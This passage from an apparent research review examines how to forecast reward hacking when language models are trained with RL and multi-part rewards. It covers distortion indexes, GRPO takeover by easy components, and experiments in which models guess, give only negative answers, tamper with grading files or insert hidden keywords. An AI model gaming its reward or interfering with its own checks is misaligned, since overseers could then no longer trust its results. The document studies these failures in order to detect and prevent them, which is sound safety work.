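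Ranking qualities by D can also mislead when the true weights differ. When they are equal, the ideal effort is the same for every quality, so the quality with the lowest D also loses the most. If the indexes stay as in the table but the true weights are 2 for correctness, 3 for clarity and 1 for honesty, honesty still has the lowest index, and its share of effort falls from an ideal 7% to 0.4%. But clarity's share falls from 64% to 29%, a loss about five times as large in percentage points. A developer who added monitoring in order of D would start with honesty, which has the smaller loss.

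The distortion index also compares the trained agent with an ideal one, while reward hacking is a change from the base policy, so the same index can occur with or without hacking. In the first example, the agent's true reward is 1.43, compared with 1.73 for an ideal division of effort. If the base policy divided its effort equally, training lowered the true reward, which is hacking. If the base policy spent 98% of its effort on correctness and 1% on each of the other qualities, the same training raised the true reward from 1.19 to 1.43.

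### What the forecaster has to know

The reward weights are the easier list to get. For a reward model, a developer can compute how the score changes as a quality changes, or edit responses and see how the score changes. The claim that the index can be computed in advance is based on these methods, which require no samples from the policy.

The true weights have to come from experts or preference surveys. If designers knew them precisely for every quality, they could put many of them straight into the reward, and the distortion would remain mainly in the qualities they can't measure. The procedure for computing the index has no step for estimating λ. Changing λ never changes the order of the Ds, but it matters a lot for severity. At λ = 0.2, the reward in the table gives effort shares of about 45%, 30% and 24%, which is much less alarming than 83%, 15% and 2%.

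Even the units matter. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing under GRPO, but it raises the D of every measured quality.

The theory leaves out most of what Holmstrom and Milgrom express with C₁₂. In the basic model, effort on one quality doesn't improve any other. The theory does allow for the possibility that careful reasoning improves accuracy and coherence together, in which case effort on a measured quality could also benefit an unmeasured one. According to the theory, this would weaken the distortion without removing it. But the forecaster wants to know whether honesty will go up or down, and a strong enough link to correctness could make it go up.

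In the earlier example, a developer gives correctness and brevity weights of 0.5 each and ignores completeness. If the developer values all three equally and λ is 0.8, correctness and brevity both have a D of 1.4, so the index predicts that the agent will over-invest in both. The covariance matrix gave the opposite forecast for correctness, because that policy's short answers were usually wrong. The index can't account for this because it has no information about how the qualities occur together. The idea of over-investing effort also fits brevity poorly, since a policy that guesses earns the brevity reward by doing less work.

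### Why more tools might make hacking worse

The theory also predicts that hacking will get worse as agents gain tools. Connecting each new tool takes about the same work, but the new tool can interact with every tool the agent already has. Ten tools form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. If developers write ten tests per tool, and each test covers one pair, they can cover every pair with ten tools, about 20% of pairs with 100, and 2% with 1,000. The share of quality that the evaluation covers approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

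A judge could give the finished work one overall score instead of testing each pair, as long as the score goes down when any of the qualities gets worse. According to the theory, a single number controls only one direction of improvement and leaves all the others free. This is mistaken, because the designers' own valuation of the work is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. A judge may well miss flaws in a long series of tool calls, but that is a problem with the judge's attention and doesn't follow from counting pairs.

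The count is also somewhat arbitrary, because most pairs of tools may never interact in a way that anyone cares about, and an analyst can count "correctness" as one quality or ten. Researchers could still test the prediction by giving one base model tool sets of different sizes and checking whether the qualities outside the evaluation deteriorate more with the larger sets. The case for the index so far consists of proofs and conjectures, with no experiment.

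### Evidence from rubrics

Some evidence comes from research on rubrics, the checklists an AI judge uses to score a response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items by whether they reward the presence or absence of something. Presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the presence items, up from 27.6%, while its rate on the absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also got longer and contained more incorrect claims.

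This is expected if effort follows weight, but the analysis is correlational, and there are other explanations. The policy had more room to improve on the presence items. Adding a required fact may also be easier to learn than avoiding mistakes, whatever the weights are.

The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) are harder to explain by weights alone. When the reward added up the rubric items, training a small model raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its answers became less appropriate by separate criteria from physicians. Changing the weights, the judge or the data didn't affect this loss, but changing how the reward combined the same items did, in medicine and dialogue and partly in science. Grouping the items so that a response had to satisfy a whole group recovered a third of the loss, and having the judge score the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%.

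When items are grouped, adding one required fact earns nothing until the response has met the rest of the group, so the effective weight of each item depends on what else is in the response. A version of the distortion theory handles such rewards by replacing the fixed weights with the slopes of the reward and of the true value at the point where the agent ends up. But a forecaster would need to know the outcome of training to calculate these slopes.

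### A coverage score in software

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, turned the idea into code. The software is an open-source library for examining reward models, and one of its modules computes what it calls a distortion index. The user lists the qualities that matter and supplies probes, which are pairs of responses labeled with the qualities they test. The module measures the difference in reward within each pair and rescales the differences so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest becomes 0. It then combines the rescaled values c for each quality:

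coverage = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

score = 1 − coverage / (highest coverage of any quality)

A high score means that a quality is neglected, whereas in the original index neglected qualities have low values. The library's score also doesn't use the true weights, so it can flag a quality that gets too little reward but not one that gets too much. A reward model that gives far too much reward for length would appear to cover length well.

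Suppose two probes for correctness give reward differences of 5 and 3, one for style gives 2, one for brevity gives 1, and the user has written none for honesty. The rescaled values are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Correctness gets a score of 0, style gets 0.75, and brevity and honesty both get 1. The module would report brevity as completely neglected even though the reward model rewards it. Honesty gets the worst possible score because it has no probe, but the reward model might reward it strongly. Nadaf uses a missing honesty probe as the worked example and treats the result as a prediction of what a policy could hack, but the result only shows what the user forgot to test.

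The library can also multiply the scores for agents with tools. With ten tools, the multiplier is about 6.6. The library caps the result at 1, so every quality that scored above about 0.15 gets a 1, which removes most of the ranking.

Nadaf's experiments concern which internal parts of two reward models produce the score, and don't test the coverage measure. Nadaf proposes a good test of the measure but hasn't run it yet. The test is to build a reward model with one quality deliberately left out, compute the scores, train a policy against that reward model, and see whether the predicted quality is the one that gets worse.

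## The view that the easiest component to earn takes over

Reward hacking can happen even when the measures are sound and the weights are well chosen. According to Li and colleagues, a policy that gets equal credit for either of two components will drift towards the one it can earn more reliably, even if both are worth having. That usually isn't the one the designers care about most, because being brief takes much less skill than being correct. Forecasting the outcome would require knowing how hard each component is to earn, how often a single response can earn both, and how much reward the combining rule gives for earning only one.

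### A model with two components

Li and colleagues proved this for a small model with a single prompt. The policy has three actions, which we could call guessing, solving and rambling in the mathematics example. Rambling earns nothing. A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. Solving produces a short correct answer with the same probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the correctness component with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. η measures how compatible the two components are, and ρ measures how often an honest attempt succeeds.

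| Behaviour | Correct and short | Short only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Solving | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let f(1, 0) be the aggregate reward of a response that is correct but long, f(0, 1) the reward of one that is short but wrong, and so on. A combining rule is *symmetric* if f(1, 0) equals f(0, 1), as it does for a plain sum or average. Guessing and solving earn both components equally often, so those cases cancel out of the comparison. In the remaining cases a guess always earns one component, while solving earns one with probability ρ. Therefore

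average reward of guessing − average reward of solving = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

This is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1 or the rule gives no reward for earning only one component. It has no term for the policy's initial tendencies.

Under these conditions GRPO eventually moves all of the probability to guessing, as long as every behaviour has some probability at the start. This is because a higher reward never lowers a response's advantage if the rest of its group stays the same, so a guess has a higher expected advantage than an attempt to solve the problem, whatever the other responses are. The theorem describes the average update, without the randomness of sampling. The result doesn't hold if solving always succeeds, because both behaviours then earn the same reward and the one that starts out more common takes over.

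The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps η fixed and so its policy can't get better at writing short correct solutions. A real policy can learn to write more of them, and a plain sum would give it double the reward for doing so.

### A case where the first covariances mislead

In one of their examples, η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the reward is the average of the two components. A guess then earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, and solving earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. The mean reward at the start is 0.255.

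| Behaviour | Starting share | Average reward | Covariance with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 50% | 0 | −0.127 |
| Guessing | 5% | 0.55 | 0.015 |
| Solving | 45% | 0.505 | 0.113 |

Going by these covariances, solving should gain more than seven times as much as guessing. It does gain more at first, because both behaviours earn far more reward than rambling and solving is more common. But once the policy has almost stopped rambling, the mean reward depends almost entirely on solving and guessing. If 90% of responses are attempts to solve and 10% are guesses, the mean reward is 0.5095. Solving earns slightly less than that, so its covariance with the reward is −0.004, while that of guessing is +0.004. Guessing then spreads and reaches 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates.

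The covariance rule fails here only because it is an approximation for low pressure. Under the exact formula for penalized training, guessing also comes out ahead of solving once β exceeds about 49.

The takeover needed ten thousand updates in a model with three behaviours, and a million with other settings, but these counts don't translate into training steps for a language model. The theorem therefore identifies what eventually takes over but can't show that a real training run will last long enough for that to happen.

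### When the takeover counts as hacking

Whether the takeover is reward hacking depends on what the designers want. They place a value w_P on correctness, the primary component, and a smaller value w_A on brevity, the auxiliary component.

| What the designers want | True reward of solving minus that of guessing | Hacking if |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | (1 − η)ρ | ρ > 0 |
| Both, weighted w_P and w_A | (1 − η)(ρ · w_P − w_A) | ρ · w_P > w_A |

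If w_P is 0.9 and the value of brevity is 0.1, solving in the example above is worth 0.83 on average and guessing is worth 0.19, so the takeover is hacking. But if a problem is so hard that ρ is 0.1, then ρ · w_P is 0.09, which is less than the value of brevity, and guessing is the better choice even by the designers' standards. A prediction of a takeover on very hard problems is therefore not necessarily a prediction of hacking.

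### What happened in real training runs

Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters for 500 steps. In mathematics, the auxiliary component rewarded either answers under 200 tokens or negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. In programming, it rewarded programs that ran in either under 60 milliseconds or under 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program met. The table gives pass@4 scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, meaning the share of new problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

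| Auxiliary component | Before training | Trained on correctness alone | Trained on the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Under 60 milliseconds | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Under 3 milliseconds | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

With the brevity component, the model learned to reply with only the answer, using nine tokens on average. When negative answers earned a reward, it gave a negative answer almost every time. With the 3-millisecond limit, 91% of its programs exited almost immediately.

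The brevity run is a weaker example of hacking than the other three, because the model still solved more problems at the end of training than at the start. Before training, its responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so the limit was probably cutting off many of its solutions. The run's score of 0.220 is a failure only in comparison with training on correctness alone.

The model learned to guess because guessing earned a higher total reward. The guessing policy's answers were always short and were right 21% of the time, so its two reward components added up to 1.21. The policy trained on correctness alone was right 50% of the time and short 20% of the time, for a total of 0.70. To beat guessing, a policy has to solve many problems in under 200 tokens. A forecaster could roughly estimate the total for guessing before training by asking the base policy for answers without any working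 and counting how many are right.

This arithmetic doesn't always predict the outcome. Some Llama models learned to reason within their limit of 128 tokens. They were right 55 to 62% of the time and short at least 93% of the time, for a total of about 1.5 or more, while the Llama runs that collapsed into guessing totalled less than 1.3. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the plain sum led to short reasoning, while a rule that adds up logarithms of transformed scores led to guessing. Yet with components worth 1 or 0, the two rules give every response the same GRPO advantage, so chance events in training probably made the difference, and nobody could have predicted it from the reward.

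The timing varied as well. With a reward for negative answers, the 30-billion-parameter model matched the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4% accuracy. With a reward for brevity, it dropped to nine-token answers early on, recovered, and swung back and forth until the end. When the researchers rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together, the smaller Qwen models adopted brevity first and negative answers later, and finished with about 2% accuracy.

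### Smaller weights and other combining rules

Giving the auxiliary component less weight did not reliably prevent it from taking over. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li and colleagues tried weights on negative answers from 0.5 down to 0.1. The lower weights delayed the takeover, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented the takeover by negative answers, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but pass@4 was only 0.213 with the same weight on brevity.

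The weight has so little effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and the two negative ones earn the auxiliary weight while the other six earn zero. The advantage of the negative answers is then 1.73 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. Correctness can outweigh the auxiliary component only in groups that contain a correct answer. In the three-behaviour model with η = 0, guessing takes over when ρ is 0.2 or less, even if a short answer is worth a thousandth of a correct one. When ρ is 0.75 or more, the takeover did not occur in any computed case where the auxiliary weight was below that of correctness. Real training data mixes easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

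Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, is more sensitive to the weights. In the model, solving wins whenever the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues trained language models with Dr.GRPO only at equal weights, where training mostly collapsed too, so this prediction is still untested.

Qwen3-4B ended up with nine-token guesses, 21% of which were correct, even when the reward was the minimum of the two components. This rule, which the theorem doesn't cover, should be safer because a short wrong answer earns nothing. A policy that the researchers trained with a different rule would have scored higher under this reward, since it was both correct and short 33% of the time. At the start of training, though, almost every full solution ran over 200 tokens and earned zero, so lucky guesses may have been the main thing training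 could reinforce.

In another run, the weight on brevity shrank whenever more than half of the responses were short. Once that happened, the weight reached zero within about twenty steps, and the rest of the training rewarded only correctness. The policy still finished with nine-token answers, because it had almost stopped writing solutions that the correctness reward could reinforce. A weak penalty on KL divergence from the base policy allowed the same collapse, and a strong one left Qwen3-4B barely more accurate than before training.

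### Variance as a guide to the dominant component

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure dominance by how much each component varies among responses to the same prompt. If the group is large, the correlation between component i and the GRPO advantage is

(σᵢ² + the sum of component i's covariances with the other components) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the component and σ that of the total. This is simply the component's correlation with the total, since the advantage is a rescaled total. If two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second component.

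A test of this view used translation from English, with one reward component for accuracy and one for readability. In the tracked Japanese runs, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. A small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. When the target language was Chinese, the share of outputs in some other language rose from 15% to 69%. A forecaster could have used the variance to predict which component would dominate, but not to predict that the model would stop translating.

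Their remedy is to divide each component by its own standard deviation before adding them up, which cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 6%. Ordinary GRPO with a large penalty for non-Chinese text cut the share to about 1%, but a developer can only add such a penalty after thinking of the exploit.

Variance is a poor guide when it comes from noise. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, a program chose among 50 options and received three rewards for each choice, with very different amounts of random noise. All three rewards were highest, on average, for the same option. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards because the noise in one reward obscured the others, not because any reward gained at another's expense.

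A forecast based on variance would also have been wrong for Qwen3-4B. Before training, 4.9% of its mathematics answers were correct and 1.1% were short. The standard deviations over all responses were therefore about 0.22 for correctness and 0.10 for brevity, yet brevity took over. The easiest component to earn therefore can't be defined as the one the policy earns most often before training. The policy rarely gave short answers at first but could learn to give them every time, which samples from the base policy don't reveal.

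Equalizing the variances didn't help in that case, and pass@4 still fell to 0.217. If only one response in a group of eight is short, separate scaling gives it an advantage of 2.65 for brevity, which strongly reinforces the first few guesses. In the three-behaviour model, separate scaling can protect solving when the components are compatible enough. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, the outcome depends on the starting policy once η is above 0.18.

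Separate scaling also works poorly when two components conflict. Each component's correlation with the combined advantage is √((1 + c)/2), where c is the correlation between the two components. This is 0.71 for uncorrelated components but only 0.22 when c is −0.9, which leaves a weak training signal for either one. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a score for staying close to a reference length. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's score on the reward model from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With separate scaling, neither score changed much. They consider this the right outcome for two equally important goals, but it means the model hardly learned anything.

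### Training on one component at a time

Because base samples don't show what a policy can easily learn, Li and colleagues rely on their 300-step probe runs, one for each component. The component that moves the policy least becomes the *anchor*, the one they trust most. They measure this movement with the usual per-token KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over the trained policy's responses. They call it *reverse KL* to distinguish it from *forward KL*, which averages over the base policy's responses.

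| Model and auxiliary component | Reverse KL, auxiliary | Reverse KL, correctness | Forward KL, auxiliary | Forward KL, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The auxiliary components moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did in mathematics, and 12 to 21 times as far in programming, as measured by reverse KL. Forward KL did not distinguish brevity from correctness on the smaller model and ranked them in the wrong order on the larger one.

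The difference arises because the base policy almost never produces the new behaviour. Suppose a probe run moves 5% of the probability to a kind of response that used to occur once in a million. Forward KL can't exceed about 0.05, however strange the new responses are, because it only measures how much less likely the old ones have become. Reverse KL is at least 0.49, or at least 1.18 if the behaviour used to occur once in a trillion.

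Dividing by the number of tokens also has a large effect. A nine-token guess at 4.18 per token totals about 38, while even a 100-token solution at 1.01 per token totals 101. If movement were measured over whole responses, the correctness probe on Qwen3-4B would probably have moved further than the brevity probe, and the method would have picked brevity as the anchor.

For forecasting, the text from a probe run is more useful than its KL divergence. A developer who trained on brevity alone and read a few nine-token answers would know what the exploit looks like. The divergence only ranks the components and doesn't show whether or when one will take over in joint training. The ranking also assumes that at least one component has no rare shortcut. In every setting Li and colleagues tried, correctness moved the policy least and was also the right component to trust.

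### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

If credit for short wrong answers causes the takeover, a developer can withdraw that credit. With correctness as the anchor, the gated reward of Li and colleagues is

reward = correct × (1 + λ · short) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much brevity matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. In the earlier GRPO example with four responses, the advantage of the correct solution rises from 0.58 to 1.73, while that of the eight-token guess falls from 0.58 to −0.58. Unlike the minimum rule, the gate still pays for a long correct solution, so the policy has something to build on before it learns to be brief.

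On Qwen3-4B with brevity, the gated reward gave a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone, and responses were 44% shorter. In the other three settings, its score was within 0.01 of the correctness-only run. Brevity lowered accuracy more on the Llama models, to between 63 and 66%, compared with 77% for correctness alone. The gate is only as reliable as the correctness check that anchors it, because an exploit that passes the check also earns the brevity bonus.

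### Components that keep each other in check

An extra component can also make hacking less likely if it gives a low score to the exploit that another component rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. The generators often drew the right objects but left out the background. Adding a component that estimates human preferences delayed this shortcut and made it milder, but the shortcut could still take over with long enough training. A KL penalty only slowed the hacking, since runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. Liang and colleagues judged this by looking at images, and don't report how often the shortcut occurred.

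Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for this kind of protection. Their components are dimensions of a learned preference model, each scaled by its own standard deviation. An exploit that gains on one dimension and loses on all the others gets a lower total advantage than a balanced response if

the sum of weight × loss over the other dimensions > weight × gain on the exploited dimension

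Suppose a reward has three equally weighted dimensions, and an exploit gains 1.5 on verbosity. If it loses 0.6 each on accuracy and safety, the total still rises by 0.3. If it loses 0.8 on each, the total falls by 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to any weighted sum, which suggests a useful check before training: a developer can write an example of each suspected exploit and score it on every component.

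Umer and colleagues also monitor each dimension's share of the variance during training, and treat a shift towards one dimension as a sign of hacking. With a component worth either 1 or 0, this sign might fade as a collapse nears completion, because the component's variance is highest when half of the responses earn it and zero when all of them do.

The protection also depends on how good the other scorers are. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured how often four image scorers correctly predicted which images people preferred. The two best, HP and ICT, were right about 88% of the time. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its caption, was right 60% of the time. Ba and colleagues argue that weak scorers like CLIP are the easiest to exploit. When they trained an image generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP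 score rose by 7.3% and its HP score fell by 4.4%. But its ICT score rose by 6.2%, so two equally accurate scorers gave opposite results on whether the images had got worse. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and the HP score had hardly changed, so a 200-step probe run would have missed the decline in HP.

Correlation between components affects how far a developer can raise each one before quality falls. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward component measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by an average of other text metrics. When they trained on each component alone, quality rose and then fell. They estimated from the same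 runs that the best pair of scores differed from the scores at which quality had peaked for each component alone.

A small example shows how correlation could cause this. Suppose both scores start at 0, quality is highest when both are 1, and it falls with the squared distance from that point. If training on the first score also raises the second by half as much, quality peaks when the first reaches 1.2. If it lowers the second by half as much, quality peaks when the first reaches 0.4. The right target for joint training is 1, so the turning point from a single-component run is wrong in both cases. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute their own result to correlation, but they didn't vary the correlation to check. Their best pair of scores also comes from a surface they fitted to the data, and no run reached that pair.

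Their remedy is to adjust the weights during training so that each score reaches its turning point and, in some versions, goes no further. Li and colleagues adapted this method in the run where they let the weight on brevity shrink to zero. But that run set a minimum for brevity instead of a maximum, so its collapse is weak evidence against the versions that set a maximum.

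## The view that training dynamics matter more than reward structure

Li and colleagues' theorem concerns what eventually takes over, regardless of the starting policy, but a real run may stop long before then. Some researchers therefore expect the outcome to depend mostly on what the base policy already does and on the training recipe, which includes the order of the problems, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate (how far each step moves the model). On this view, the same reward can lead to hacking in one run and not in another.

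In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight off-the-shelf models arithmetic puzzles to solve in code. A model could also earn the reward by tampering with the files that defined and checked the puzzle, but only two learned to do so. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to cheat, using about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, around 1.2% of which cheated. With the reward unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B now cheated at peak rates of 80 to 90%. Smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. In a separate test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, three small models started hacking later when 5% of the examples cheated than when 10 or 20% did.

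### Equal rewards and unequal growth

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical reason why starting habits matter. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, all for the same reward of 1. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), which falls when

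p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p)

For example, if p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, the average reward rises by ten percentage points, but correctness falls from 40% to 36%.

The exact formula behind the covariance rule would leave q unchanged on any one prompt, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor. Ordinary gradient training can change their relative probabilities. Moya and colleagues show that q grows whenever the sum of two terms is positive. The first, *hack bias*, is never negative and increases with q, because exploits that are already common contribute more to each update. The second, *leakage*, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses.

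In the simplest policy, with one adjustable parameter for each kind of response (correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected), leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. The exploit therefore gains relative to correct responses only if it already makes up more than half of accepted responses. The same reward would move two policies in opposite directions if one started above half and the other below. In a language model, all behaviours share parameters, so an exploit may start gaining from a much smaller share. Leakage depends on the network, so a forecaster can't compute it from the reward alone.

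### A planted keyword

The AI company Prime Intellect, in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), measured the effect of starting frequency with an exploit that consists of a single word. It trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write short texts for 100 steps. The reward was

reward = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where the visible part scores the task in the prompt, and the hidden part is 1 if the text contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt never asks for the word.

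In the first experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Expected uses in a batch of 128 | Steps until half the stories use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
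| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

If each step adds the same amount to the log-odds of using the word, as in Lu and Jiang's example with two responses, the results for "forgotten" and "midnight" both imply a gain of about 0.23 per step. At that rate, "copper" would take about 25 steps and "Tuesday" about 28. Both took much longer, probably because training can't reinforce a word that doesn't appear. At the starting frequencies, about two thirds of batches would contain no "copper" and about four fifths would contain no "Tuesday".

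The lowest frequencies are very rough estimates. Those for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so chance could easily have changed their order. The words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. As "Tuesday" spread, the frequencies of nine other tracked words changed by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, apparently because the model had switched to a different kind of story. "Copper" can describe the colour of leaves in a forest story, and it caused almost no such changes. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may therefore come from its poor fit.

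Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to develop but are still a risk. The delay may be enough protection for a developer whose run ends at step 100.

### Competition from the intended task

For its other experiments, Prime Intellect added checks to the visible task, such as whether the response had exactly five sentences and no commas. The hidden word was "silver". The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same across the runs in the table, and only the scoring of the visible task changed.

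| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts say "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect explains this by *competing gradients*. A response affects training almost entirely through whether it scored better or worse than the others in its group. Differences in the visible scores determine most of that comparison, but when the visible scores are all the same, the hidden reward determines which response ranks higher.

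GRPO makes this effect very strong, as it did with the reward for negative answers. Suppose the hidden word has a weight of 0.1 and one response in a group of eight contains it. If all eight have the same visible score, that response gets an advantage of 2.65. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.33 and that response has an average visible score, its advantage is 0.29. Dr.GRPO would give it the same advantage in both cases, so any competition would need another source, such as a limit on the size of each update.

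On this view, hacking occurs only if the policy sometimes produces the exploit, the exploit's reward varies within a group, and the visible task does not dominate the update. The variation in the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when half of the texts contained "silver". The variance of any yes-or-no component peaks at one half, so the peak gives almost no warning.

The table is weaker evidence for the account than it looks. The two runs in which the model could gradually improve on the visible task differ from each other by 19 steps, while the slower saturated run is only 7 steps ahead of the nearer one. The runs also differ in whether the reward requires every check, requires any one check or averages the checks. Prime Intellect presents the result as a case for looking at dynamics as well as at how well developers specify the reward, but it is also evidence that the structure of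 the reward matters.

The same is true of an attempt to block the word. The company added a check that no word may contain the letter "v", so any response with "silver" fails it. The word then spread more readily. So many English words contain a "v" that the check held the visible score down, and once that score stopped rising, saying the hidden word was the main way left to increase the reward. A developer could have predicted from the formula that the check wouldn't block the word. One of the published prompts has nine checks, so a tenth would be worth a tenth of the visible score. Saying "silver" and failing that check would still increase the total reward if the hidden weight were more than about 9%. But the formula doesn't show that the word would spread more readily.

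Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the competition between hacking and honest solutions without changing the reward for any response. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems where a response could interfere with its own grading. Both models tried this often from the first step but usually failed. From about step 10 to step 25 they mostly attempted honest solutions, and then they went back to hacking with a version that worked. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses per step could count towards the update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, but the Llama model, which solved fewer of them, still did.

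Other studies have also found more hacking on harder tasks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a similar programming environment and found hacking in all ten unmonitored runs on hard problems and in six of ten on easier ones. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking appeared on average about 70 steps later on the easier problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five already trained models play three games in which they could cheat, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder.

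Roth's team also found that forbidding hacking in the prompt reduced cheating in all five models but didn't eliminate it. Prime Intellect had seen the opposite during training. When the prompt told the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals or metallic colours, "silver" took over at step 41 instead of step 64. That instruction didn't mention cheating, and it may have made the model more likely to produce the word.

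### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues try to predict when an exploit will take over by simulating the whole training recipe. Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the model's billions of parameters with three probabilities for each training problem, which are the chances that a response will be correct, a hack or something else.

A simulated step starts with the problems that the recipe schedules for that step. SimHack draws as many responses as the recipe calls for, according to each problem's current probabilities, and then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch:

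new probabilities ∝ α(B) · old probabilities + β(B)

B is the batch of simulated outcomes, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. For example, if many responses to one problem earn reward by hacking, β can raise the probability of hacking on other problems. Each outcome counts in proportion to its GRPO advantage.

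The actual program applies the rule to log-odds. It keeps the starting log-odds of each behaviour fixed and tracks how far training has shifted them. Without a smoothing term, the shift Δ changes by

new Δ = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where η is the learning rate and the program calculates A and b from the batch. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. If training has shifted the log-odds of a correct response relative to "other" by 0.5 and those of hacking by 3, the probabilities become 25% correct, 15% hacking and 60% other.

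A and b depend on learned numbers for each problem, which determine how strongly that problem influences other problems and is influenced by them. Deng and colleagues choose these numbers to make the behaviour in a few real runs as likely as possible. They then simulate a new recipe 100 times to get a spread of onsets, the steps at which hacks first make up half of the responses.

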